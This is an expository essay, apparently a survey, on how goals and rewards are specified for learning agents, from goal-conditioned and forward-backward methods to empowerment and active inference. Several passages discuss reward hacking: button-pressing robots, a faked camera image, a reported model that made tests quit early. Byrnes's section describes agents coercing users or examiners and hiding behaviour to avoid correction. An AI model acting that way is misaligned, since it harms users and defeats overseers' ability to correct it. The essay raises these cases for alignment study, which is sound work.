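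The new method, with 32 layers, clearly beat the 64-layer contrastive agents on seven of 12 tasks. In an ant maze enlarged to four times its usual dimensions, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the contrastive agent. It did worse on a hard pushing task, where the arm rarely touched the cube by chance, so the agent had little to learn from.

The humanoid that fell had the same target as the one that stayed upright, so a goal state doesn't fully define a task. Someone still has to decide whether the agent must stay in the goal state or only pass through it.

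### What the experimenters supplied

The designer must also choose which parts of the state count towards the goal. In the ant maze of Eysenbach and colleagues, only the robot's position on the floor mattered, so it could arrive in any posture. A goal that fixed every joint angle and speed would have been much harder to reach. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* contrasts such "goal engineering" with reward engineering.

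The simulators in most of these experiments gave the agents the exact coordinates of their own bodies and any objects they had to move. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors or learn from images, which was harder in the 2022 experiments.

Simulators also put everything back in place after each run. The agent that learned to insert a peg needed nearly 16,000 fresh starts before its first success. In a workshop, a person or another machine would have to put the peg back each time.

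### What a goal state leaves out

Suppose a robot has to bring a cup of tea to a table, and its goal specifies only the cup's position on the table. The robot can knock over a vase on the way and still reach the goal. The designer could add an intact vase to the goal, but would then have to do the same for everything else in the room. If the goal were instead the complete state of the room, given for example by a photograph, the robot would also have to match details that don't matter, such as the cat's position.

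Specifying only a goal state also makes all failures equally bad. Suppose the robot can reach the table by a stairway, which takes 10 steps but carries a 5% chance of a fall that ends the run, or by a ramp, which takes 20 steps and is safe. With a discount of 0.99, the stairs have a value of $0.95 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.86, and the ramp has a value of $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. The robot takes the stairs, because a fall has the same value as never setting out, which is zero. With a reward function, the designer could add a penalty of 1 for falling, which would lower the value of the stairs to about 0.81 and make the ramp the better choice.

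A goal state doesn't distinguish partial success from complete failure. A cup a centimetre from the right place and a cup in pieces on the floor both count as not being at the goal. A single goal state can also describe only one acceptable outcome. If someone wants exactly one of two windows open, the designer has to choose which one, although richer kinds of goal can cover both cases.

Bastankhah and colleagues got an agent to avoid one room on its way to a goal. They gave the room's states the goal's list of numbers with every sign reversed, which made their similarity to the goal as low as possible. The agent found other routes, both during training and afterwards. Since similarity acts as this agent's reward, the change amounted to a penalty for entering the room.

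### Adding the reward after training

Rewards can express penalties and degrees of success, but an agent usually has to train again for each new reward. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed doing almost all of the training before anyone chooses a reward.

The robot at the fork shows why this is possible. It already knows how often each turn leads to each place. If being in the kitchen is worth 1, the office 3 and the hall 0, turning left is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.9$ and turning right is worth $0.2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 1.7$. If somebody then paints the office and the owner changes its reward to −1, the totals become 0.5 and −0.3, and the robot should turn left. It can work this out from the same visit counts. As in Abel and colleagues' test for tasks, value is a sum of rewards weighted by visits:

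$$Q_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\, r(s'),$$

where $M(s,a,s')$ is the discounted count of later visits to $s'$.

For a realistic robot, a table of these counts would be far too large. The counts also depend on what the robot does after the first turn, and so on which reward it is pursuing. Touati and Ollivier's method, called forward–backward representations, deals with both problems. It learns a whole family of policies, each identified by a list of numbers $z$, and approximates the counts with two networks:

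$$M(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s').$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in a reference set of states. The forward network $F$ describes where the agent will go from a state, and the backward network $B$ describes how a state can be reached. The product $F^\top B$ compares visits with a base rate, much as the contrastive score does, but without the logarithm. This makes it possible to add up rewards over states. Substituting the approximation into the formula for $Q_r$ gives

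$$Q_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\left[B(s')\, r(s')\right].$$

During training, the policy for each $z$ learns to choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If the designer later sets $z = z_r$, that quantity is the policy's own value under the reward $r$, so the policy is optimal if the approximation is exact. *P-BFM* (2026) gives the practical recipe, which is to take $N$ sample states and calculate

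$$z_r \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B(s_i)\, r(s_i).$$

The method uses the designer's reward only to compute this average, which the agent can act on without further training. Reaching a goal state $g$ is the special case in which only $g$ has a reward, so $z_r$ is a multiple of $B(g)$.

Researchers call this pretraining reward-free, and nobody supplies a reward during it. But the program still trains each policy to increase a scalar, $F^\top z$, which is the policy's value under the rewards that correspond to that $z$. Afterwards, the designer has to write a reward function and may get it wrong.

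The method also compresses every reward into a fixed-length list of numbers, $z_r$, so different rewards with the same $z_r$ lead to the same policy. Training is difficult too, because the forward network and the policies depend on each other. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler version in which the forward and backward networks describe only the behaviour that produced the data.

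Humanoid robots are a hard test because an agent that explores without guidance mostly falls over. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains that earlier reward-free methods worked in simple environments but struggled with such unstable bodies. Its method adds unlabelled recordings of movement to the pretraining and uses a form of adversarial imitation to steer the policies towards them. The resulting model could make a simulated humanoid copy motions, reach poses and maximise new rewards without training on any of these tasks. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) praises its adaptability and natural movement. This success depends on the recordings, which provide examples of useful behaviour without anyone having to score them.

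*BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on this method to train a humanoid controller from simulated practice and motion-capture recordings. *P-BFM* also gives the policy information about the ground, so it can adapt the robot's steps to the terrain while the reward determines the robot's task.

A reward added after training can depend only on what the backward network receives as input. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that this input covers only the robot's joints and body in a controller for the G1 humanoid robot. A designer can reward the robot for raising its arm, but not for opening a door, because the input doesn't include the door's position.

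## Goals held inside the agent

A designer supplies both a photograph of the finished task and a reward added after training. People set many of their own goals without receiving a score for reaching them. An agent without an outside score needs an internal way to turn its observations into a goal. Researchers have proposed several methods, most of which still produce a number.

### Where the reward belongs

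Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, always treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, because the reward "defines the task facing the agent" and the agent must therefore not be able to change it at will. According to *Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the textbook, an agent can still set internal rewards for itself along the way. The convention fits a wider habit that Abel and colleagues call the environment spotlight, in which researchers model environments and pay much less attention to agents.

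Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, objects that the world doesn't provide rewards. He argues that it only changes state, and the agent interprets the change. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post that takes up his argument, compares reward to colour. The brain constructs colour from electrical signals, and it must also work out from its signals whether something good has happened. When a football crosses the goal line, for example, one team's supporters are delighted and the other's are dismayed, though both see the same event.

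To see what difference this makes, suppose that the agent computes its own reward from the observation $o_t$, its action $a_t$ and its memory $m_t$:

$$r_t = f(o_t, a_t, m_t).$$

If $f$ is fixed and ignores the memory, training is unchanged, because the learning algorithm gets the same number at the same moment. A vacuum robot that gets a reward of 1 for each gram of dirt learns the same behaviour whether we count the dirt sensor's software as part of the robot or part of its surroundings.

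When the goal is held inside the agent, two agents in the same environment can have different goals, like the football supporters. The reward can also depend on what the agent remembers, so an agent that wants exactly one coffee can count its coffees without needing a light on the machine. But the agent can mistakenly reward itself, for example when it takes a shadow for dirt and tries to pick it up.

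Something must still stop the agent's learning component from changing $f$, and Sutton and Barto would draw the agent's boundary around that component and treat $f$ as part of the environment.

Researchers already build agents that generate rewards internally. A curious agent, for instance, might use its prediction error as a reward, which makes it look for things it doesn't yet understand. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an agent still learns to maximise a scalar, even though it no longer comes from outside.

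*Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that prediction error is also a poor account of human curiosity. The night sky is among the most predictable things people see, but they have studied it for thousands of years. The post also uses Rosa Cao's example of a stone that produces an endless, steady stream of blood. After a day or two, an agent that rewards itself for prediction errors could predict the stream perfectly and would lose interest. A scientist would grow more puzzled every day, because being able to predict the stream doesn't explain it. The post argues against only this internal reward, and accepts that a different one might lead an agent to look for explanations.

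### Received rewards and utility functions

An agent can compute its reward internally and still care only about the reward signal. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey contrasted agents that maximise the reward they receive with agents that apply a utility function to their own predictions. The first kind chooses the action with the highest expected return, and the second kind chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

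$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U(h).$$

Here $h$ is a possible history, $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability of $h$ after action $a$ under the agent's model, and $U(h)$ is how good $h$ is by the agent's present standards.

Suppose a supervisor presses a button to give a robot a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, and the robot can reach the button. In ten minutes, the robot could put away five pieces of rubbish or press the button 100 times. An agent that maximises received reward presses the button, because that earns 100 and cleaning earns 5. An agent whose utility function counts the rubbish in the bin expects a utility of 5 from cleaning and 0 from pressing, so it cleans. It may know that the button produces reward, but its utility function doesn't include reward.

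Both agents choose by a scalar, but the scalars measure different things. The second agent's behaviour also depends on what its utility function takes as input. If $U$ counts the rubbish visible in the camera's image of the bin, the robot could score highly by hanging a photograph of a full bin in front of the camera. A utility function that takes the whole history as input could give this a low score, but only if it can distinguish the photograph from a real full bin.

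Dewey didn't expect designers to write down the right utility function. He proposed an agent that considers many possible functions and weights each one by how probable it is, given the evidence so far:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

Suppose an office robot has to decide whether to throw away some old papers. Throwing them away has a utility of 1 if the owner wants them gone and −4 if the owner needs them, and the robot assigns these cases probabilities of 70% and 30%. The expected utility of throwing them away is therefore $0.7 - 1.2 = -0.5$, while leaving them has a utility of 0. If asking the owner reduces utility by 0.1 and always gets a true answer, then asking first has an expected utility of $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$, so the robot asks.

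Someone still has to tell the agent what counts as evidence about the utility function. The weights depend on the history, which the agent's actions help determine. If the robot treats any "yes" as proof that the owner wants the papers gone, it could gain by pestering the owner until they agree.

### What a trained policy pursues

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on reward usually does not try to get reward, contrary to Dewey's assumption. In a policy-gradient update, the reward scales a change to the policy's parameters. When the trained policy chooses an action, it takes only the current situation as input. Reward therefore strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may not involve reward.

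Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each success probably came from computations for recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin, so training strengthens those. If the agent later learns that the button causes the updates, it still has no reason to press it, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek updates. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it could change the agent into one that no longer puts rubbish away.

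Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A person who would rather eat pizza without reward than receive the reward without the pizza does not meet this definition. Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and he expects intelligent agents to do so weakly, but not as their main motive.

Standard theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action in every situation. If the rubbish robot presses the button by accident once in a million runs, there is only about a 1% chance that it will do so in 10,000 training runs, and an action that the robot never tries can't earn a reward. Turner adds that if the theorems applied to people, they would travel to the other side of the world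 to take a very rewarding drug.

Turner argues that selecting policies with high reward doesn't necessarily select policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for policies that pursue reward, the goal, or red objects.

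This reply is weaker when training rewards behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task. If the supervisor rewards the robot whenever the floor looks clean, pushing rubbish under a rug earns as much reward as putting it in the bin and takes less time, so training favours it. The OpenAI model that learned to make programs quit before their tests had run is a real example. But even this behaviour doesn't show what the model pursues, because it could have learned a trick that worked without representing reward at all. To find out, researchers would need to test the model when it has information showing that the trick no longer earns reward.

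Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of its environment. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest total predicted reward does pursue reward, or at least its own prediction of it. According to a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has disputed Turner's view, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

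Many planning agents fall between the two cases because they judge plans by a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives addiction as a human example. Many people refuse a highly rewarding drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function to match what they value.

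A critic can accept all this and still call reward a kind of goal, because "goal" has two meanings. A goal can be a target state, such as eating an ice cream, or a success metric, which an agent uses to judge which states are worth pursuing. On this view, agents learn target states by optimising a success metric. If an agent stops learning after training, its target states may be all that matters. But an agent that keeps learning has to decide when to stop pursuing a familiar target and try something that might be better, and it seems to need a common measure to compare the two.

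In theories of human motivation, reward is supposed to be simple enough to correspond to innate signals and also to be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve, as de Font Reaulx points out in slides from 2026. A sweet taste may meet the first requirement, but few people would call it their ultimate goal.

### Goals that sort experiences

The utility functions and success metrics above assume that the agent already has a description of the world to evaluate. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that the agent's goal also determines this description. For example, someone trying to cross a busy road needs to notice the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to know which approaching vehicles are free taxis.

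The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that only particular things are real and that people group them into concepts to suit their own purposes. A mug, a glass and a bowl all count as cups for a thirsty person, because that person can drink from any of them.

Amir and colleagues call a sequence of actions and observations an experience, and define a goal much as Bowling and colleagues do, as a preference relation over distributions of experiences. If neither of two distributions is better for the goal, they belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or purpose. In symbols, the telic state that contains the distribution $P$ is

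$$[P] = \{\, Q : Q \sim P \,\}.$$

Suppose you can walk to the park by any of six routes. If you care only about getting there, all six are equally good and form a single telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, they form two telic states, one of routes that pass a café and one of routes that don't. The second goal requires you to distinguish between routes that the first lets you treat as the same, even though the streets haven't changed.

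For an agent that acts partly at random, telic states contain distributions of experiences. Suppose your goal is to have at least a 90% chance of getting coffee, and you don't care about anything beyond that. Every policy with a chance of 90% or more then belongs to the good telic state. An agent learns by reducing the statistical divergence between its own distribution and the desired telic state. If it measures this with the KL divergence and currently gets coffee with probability $p < 0.9$, the divergence from the nearest acceptable distribution is

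$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{p} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{1-p}.$$

This is about 0.55 when $p$ is 40%, 0.12 when it is 70%, and zero when it reaches 90%.

The goal is only an ordering, but the agent still learns by reducing a number, so it has a training score. No reward is equivalent to the goal, because the ordering violates the independence axiom. A 100% chance of coffee and a 90% chance are equally good for this goal, but mixing each half and half with an 80% chance gives 90% and 85%, and only the 90% chance is acceptable. If the goal were instead the highest possible chance of coffee, a reward of 1 for getting coffee would rank the policies correctly.

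Amir and colleagues describe their theory as an extension of reward-based learning and treat maximising expected reward as one of many possible goals. They doubt that an explanation based on reward is always satisfying, even when one is possible. For example, a musician may enjoy intricate patterns linking what they play to what they hear, and a reward function that reproduced the musician's choices might not explain why the music is worth playing.

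They also predict that agents with telic states will learn some tasks faster. In their example, a rat gets food only if it visits several places in order, with a time limit between visits. They argue that ordinary methods would generally need an exponentially large state space, because the state has to record which places the rat has visited and how much time has passed. But because the order is fixed, a count of completed visits is enough to record the places. With ten places, a limit of 20 steps, and a rule that a missed deadline sends the rat back to the start, the count and a timer have only about 200 combinations, which a reward machine could easily handle.

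The main advantage would be that nobody has to work out this memory by hand. However, Amir and colleagues assume the rat already has a sufficiently detailed representation of its goal. They predict the faster learning but don't test it. They also call the origin of goals a fundamental challenge for any complete theory.

### Goals as programs

A preference over distributions is precise, but an agent can't store it as a list of every possible comparison, so it needs a shorter representation. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare this representation to a sentence, which has both a form (its syntax) and a meaning (its semantics). "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog" have different forms but the same meaning.

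On this account, a reward function is syntax and the preferences it expresses are its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviours in the same order. The results about windows and coffee machines then concern what Markov rewards, one language for goals, can express. A language may also be worth using for reasons other than what it can express. Markov rewards, for example, fit easily into many existing algorithms because they suit dynamic programming, which computes a state's value from the values of neighbouring states.

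Abel and Ho also stress that people can combine goals. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can combine the two into one goal, and then lengthen training runs gradually. Combining the behaviours directly would not work as well. In their example, a rat heading for a big piece of cheese can collect a small piece of blue cheese on one route or a small piece of pink cheese on another. Averaging the two routes might take it straight to the big cheese, missing both small pieces. If it combines the goals before planning, it finds a route that collects all three.

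Programs are a natural way to write goals that people can combine. Guy Davidson and colleagues, in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), studied single-player games that people invented, and represented each game as a program that reads a record of play and returns a score. Such a program might look for throws in which the player stands behind a rug, lets go of a ball, and the ball comes to rest in a bin. A simple scoring rule would be

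$$\text{score} = 2 \times (\text{balls in the bin}) - (\text{balls that hit the lamp}).$$

A player who gets three balls in the bin and hits the lamp once scores 5. The player can make a new game by replacing the bin with a box, adding a time limit or allowing only left-handed throws, and each change alters one part of the program. Davidson and colleagues used the games they collected to build a system that generates new ones. People judging the generated games couldn't tell them from the human examples when the two were similar in kind.

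A program with a counter can check that a robot has opened a window exactly as often as it has shut it, which a reward machine can't do. Such programs still output a number, and Abel and Ho point out that they fit well with Sutton's reward hypothesis. But the program also shows, in readable form, how the player earned that number. A player who scores 5 can see that they lost a point over the lamp, whereas an agent that receives only the 5 can't. The agent still has to choose the program, and the score doesn't explain why it would choose one program over another.

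### A reward network that users can correct

David Silver and Richard Sutton's book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes a different way to produce goals for agents that learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. Silver and Sutton note that many measurable quantities, such as heart rates, exam results, profits and energy use, could serve as a reward, but no single one would suit every user. They suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a scalar reward suited to the user's goal.

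If a user asks for help with getting fit, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user can also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe the arrangement as optimisation at two levels. If $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters and $F$ for the user's feedback, it is roughly

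$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\pi_\phi)\right], \qquad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\phi(t)\Big].$$

The agent learns to maximise the network's reward, and the system adjusts the network to get better feedback from people. This lets a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

Suppose the network's first reward is the number of steps in thousands plus the hours of sleep. A day with 12,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 17, and a day with 8,000 steps and eight hours scores 16, so the agent encourages the first kind of day. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network might double the weight on sleep. The scores then become 22 and 24, so the agent encourages the second kind of day instead.

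Byrnes objects that a capable agent could raise such a reward in ways the user would hate. It could threaten to kill the user unless they exercise, or attach their step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker recorded 40,000 steps while the user slept for eight hours, the adjusted reward would be 56, more than for any ordinary day. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result five years away could bribe or threaten the examiner.

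Silver has suggested that feedback would help to prevent this. In a podcast interview, he said that a system told to make paperclips would change course once it began to distress people, if its overall goal was to support their well-being, but that making this safe would need an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the feedback is just another measurement, which the agent could improve by coercing or manipulating the user.

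Byrnes also doubts that adjusting the network would help. If the network chooses weights for 100 measurements, and every combination leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, then no choice of weights can make the agent safe. This argument depends on every combination being dangerous. Byrnes supports that claim with examples and by challenging Silver and Sutton to write down a reward that he can't find a way to exploit.

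The objection is strongest for agents that can anticipate correction. A user who finds their tracker on a paint shaker can complain, and the designers can change the reward. Byrnes agrees that this cycle of training, checking and correcting works for today's agents. But an agent that can plan well over the long term would treat correction as an obstacle, and might hide its behaviour until nobody could stop it. A reward that covers only the next hour would reduce this danger, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, but that nobody has found one yet.

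Silver and Sutton's proposal changes the source of the reward and how often it can vary, but keeps scalars at both levels. The network gives the agent a numerical reward, and the user's feedback must also become a number that training can increase.

### Coherence

In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that agents need another principle alongside reward whenever their current observations don't tell them everything they need to know. People often deal with this by rearranging their surroundings. A cook lays out the ingredients before starting, and skilled Tetris players rotate pieces on the screen instead of in their heads. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes the address of a museum in a notebook, and Inga, who doesn't have the disease and remembers the address. They argued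 that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent could learn to keep a notebook, because the notes would help it earn more reward later. But writing down an address brings no immediate reward, and helps only if the agent later reads it. If an untrained agent does each at the right moment one time in 100, independently, it does both on average only once in 10,000 attempts. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that reward maximisation doesn't explain such behaviour well, even if the behaviour increases reward in the end. They propose that agents also seek coherence, which they describe as a good fit between the agent and its environment.

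They don't want coherence to be just another reward added to the first, so they change the kind of number that the agent uses. Many agents estimate value by multiplying features, which describe the environment, by weights, which represent what the agent values. Harutyunyan and colleagues make both of them complex numbers. A complex number has a size and an angle, called its phase, and can be drawn as an arrow. If a feature $\phi$ and a weight $w$ have phases $\theta_\phi$ and $\theta_w$, their contribution to value is

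$$w^*\phi = |w||\phi|\left[\cos(\theta_\phi - \theta_w) + i \sin(\theta_\phi - \theta_w)\right],$$

where $w^*$ is $w$ with its phase reversed.

Suppose the sizes are 2 and 3. If the phases differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 3 and the imaginary part is about 5.2. If the phases match, the real part rises to 6 and the imaginary part falls to zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the imaginary part as a measure of the agent's confusion. Organising a workspace or consulting a notebook would bring the phases closer together and so increase the real part without waiting for a reward. An agent could also shrink the imaginary part by setting the weight to zero, but that would make the real part zero too, so a small imaginary part isn't enough on its own.

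Harutyunyan and colleagues provide no algorithm or experiments for their proposal, and they don't specify how an agent would learn the right phases for something like a museum's address. With several features, the imaginary parts can also cancel out. If another feature of the same size had a phase difference of −60 degrees, the total imaginary part would be zero, even though neither feature matched its weight. The researchers suggest using a standard measure of alignment for such cases.

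A complex number is equivalent to a pair of real numbers, so an ordinary network could do the same calculations. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention a network with real-valued weights that did something similar. When researchers trained it on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, it developed phases that matched the pattern of the task. This suggests that phases can be useful, but also that a network can learn them without complex numbers.

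An agent can't choose the action with the largest complex value, because complex numbers have no natural order. Harutyunyan and colleagues see this as an opportunity, since taking a maximum is a major source of instability in reinforcement learning. But their agent still tries to increase the real part of its value, and the real part is a scalar.

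## Empowerment and free energy in place of reward

Harutyunyan and colleagues would keep reward and add coherence. Other researchers want to drop task rewards and derive behaviour from a single principle that applies to any agent in any environment. The best-known candidates are empowerment and active inference, and a newer one is maximum occupancy.

### Keeping options open

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no wine to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to argue that people value being prepared, and that a measure of preparedness could guide an agent that has no particular goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005. The empowerment of a state $s$ is the most information that the agent's actions can carry about its later state:

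$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Here $I(A; S' \mid s)$ is the mutual information, which measures how many bits the action $A$ conveys about the next state $S'$. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and its moves always work unless a wall blocks them. In the open, the five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so only three outcomes remain and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The agent reaches 1.58 bits only if it makes the three outcomes equally likely. If it chose the five actions equally often, it would stay put 60% of the time and convey only 1.37 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and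 Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that the maximising choice of actions is used only to score the state and doesn't predict what anyone will do there.

*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that when actions always work as intended, empowerment effectively counts the different states the agent can reach. Randomness in the outcomes lowers empowerment. If the floor is so slippery that the agent slides in a random direction whatever it does, it may end up in many places, but its empowerment is zero because its actions make no difference. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence also counts only if the agent can sense it. For example, a robot gains no empowerment from switching on a light it can't see.

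An agent guided by empowerment moves to whichever nearby state has the most empowerment. It avoids death without any penalty for dying, because a dead agent has no influence and so has zero empowerment. Salge and colleagues don't present the measure as a form of curiosity. The agent must know how its surroundings respond to its actions before it can calculate its empowerment, and it will stay in a highly empowered state even if it already knows that state well.

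Looking one step ahead is usually not enough, so researchers consider sequences of several actions. In two steps the agent can reach 13 cells from open space but only six from the corner. The amount of computation grows quickly, because with five actions to choose from at each step there are 3,125 five-step sequences and nearly ten million ten-step sequences.

Salge and colleagues call empowerment a "pseudo-utility", because it assigns a number to each state. In a fixed environment this number doesn't depend on the agent's policy. An agent that always steps to the most empowered neighbouring state therefore behaves exactly as if that number were its reward and its discount were zero, even though nobody wrote that reward for a particular task.

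### Acting to make predictions come true

Active inference starts from the fact that living things stay within a narrow range of conditions. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water and soon dies out of it. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) describe this as avoiding surprise, which they define as $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability of the observation $o$ under the agent's model of the world.

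An agent usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate an upper bound, the free energy:

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid o)\,\right] - \log p(o).$$

Here $q(x)$ is the agent's current belief about the hidden causes $x$. The agent can lower its free energy by improving this belief, which shrinks the first term, or by acting so that it observes something more probable, which shrinks the second. In this theory, perception and action therefore minimize the same quantity.

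Friston and colleagues report that their friends and peers always object that an agent that minimizes surprise should find a dark room and stay there. They reply that it can do so only for a while, as it does at night. Sooner or later it will become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, and those states are surprising for a living body. This reply works only if the agent's model already treats thirst and hunger as improbable. Natural selection can explain why an animal's model does, but somebody has to build that expectation into a robot.

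### Parking a car without a reward

To show that an agent could learn this way, Friston and colleagues used the problem of the car in the valley, on which Ng and Russell had tested their algorithm. The car has to park near the top of the hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

Friston and colleagues described the desired result as a probability distribution concentrated around the parking place, instead of giving the agent a reward. They then built a training environment in which extra forces carried the car to the parking place without any action by the agent. They adjusted these forces until the car's long-run distribution over positions and speeds was as close as possible to the desired one.

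The agent spent 16 trials in this environment without controlling the car. Random pushes moved the car, and the agent learned to predict how it would return to the parking place. The researchers then removed the extra forces and let the agent act. It still expected to move as it had in training, and it acted to cancel any difference between what it expected and what it sensed. The car backed up the opposite slope, climbed the hill and stayed at the top, even when the researchers added a gusty wind. As they lowered the agent's confidence in its expectations, the car first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then wavered at the bottom, and finally stopped resisting gravity.

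The agent had no reward and learned no value function, but Friston and colleagues concede that one could say they had "done all the hard work" by creating the training environment. The forces in that environment already solved the problem, and the agent learned to reproduce the resulting motion, so the method resembles learning from demonstrations that the environment provides. The agent also had the correct form of the equations of motion and had to learn only their parameters. Friston and colleagues answer that the desired states are the experimenters' and not the agent's, and that the agent only has to improve its predictions. This describes the agent fairly, but it means that the designer supplies the goal. In a later version of the test, in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the agent receives a cost function directly but still learns no value function.

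### Preferences as probabilities

The car's agent didn't compare plans. Later forms of active inference do, by calculating an expected free energy for each sequence of actions $a$. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write it as

$$G(a) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left[\,Q(s \mid a)\,\|\,C(s)\,\right]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\,\mathrm{H}\left[P(o \mid s)\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

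$Q(s \mid a)$ is the agent's prediction of the states its actions will lead to, and $C(s)$ is the distribution of states it prefers. A designer can also state the preferences as a distribution over observations, since the agent's model links states to observations. Risk measures how far the prediction is from the preference. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations in the predicted states, so it is high where observations reveal little about the true state. The agent picks the actions with the lowest sum of risk and ambiguity.

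Suppose a robot can recharge at either of two docks that suit its preferences equally well. At the first, a light always shows correctly whether the battery is charging. At the second, the light comes on half the time whether or not the battery is charging, which adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the ambiguity, so the robot goes to the first dock. A reward for a charged battery wouldn't favor either dock unless the information helped the robot charge its battery later.

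Matching a distribution also differs from maximising a reward. Suppose the preferred distribution is a 90% chance of a charged battery and a 10% chance of a flat one, and ambiguity plays no part. A plan that produces exactly those chances has zero risk. A plan that is certain to leave the battery charged has a risk of $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11, so the agent prefers the plan that fails one time in ten. It also prefers that plan to a certain flat battery. Preferring a gamble to both of the outcomes it mixes violates the independence axiom, so no reward can produce the same ranking.

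The difference disappears as the preferences become sharper. Da Costa and colleagues turn any reward $R(s)$ into a preference by setting

$$C(s) \propto e^{\beta R(s)}.$$

If a charged battery has a reward of 1 and a flat one 0, $\beta = 2.2$ gives the 90% and 10% above. With $\beta = 5$, the preferred chance of a charged battery is 99.3%. The risk is then about 0.18 for the plan that fails one time in ten and less than 0.01 for the certain plan, so the agent chooses the certain plan. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the plan with the least expected free energy always has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward and the agent can observe the state directly, it chooses the one whose future state is most uncertain.

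That result applies to fixed sequences of actions, but a good policy has to respond to what happens along the way. Suppose one door leads to a room with a prize on the left or the right, with equal probability, and the agent can see which side once it is inside. Another door leads to a guaranteed prize worth 0.6 as much. An agent that looks before it turns can take the first door and get the full prize every time. But "first door, then left" and "first door, then right" each win the prize only half the time, so an agent that compares fixed sequences takes the second door.

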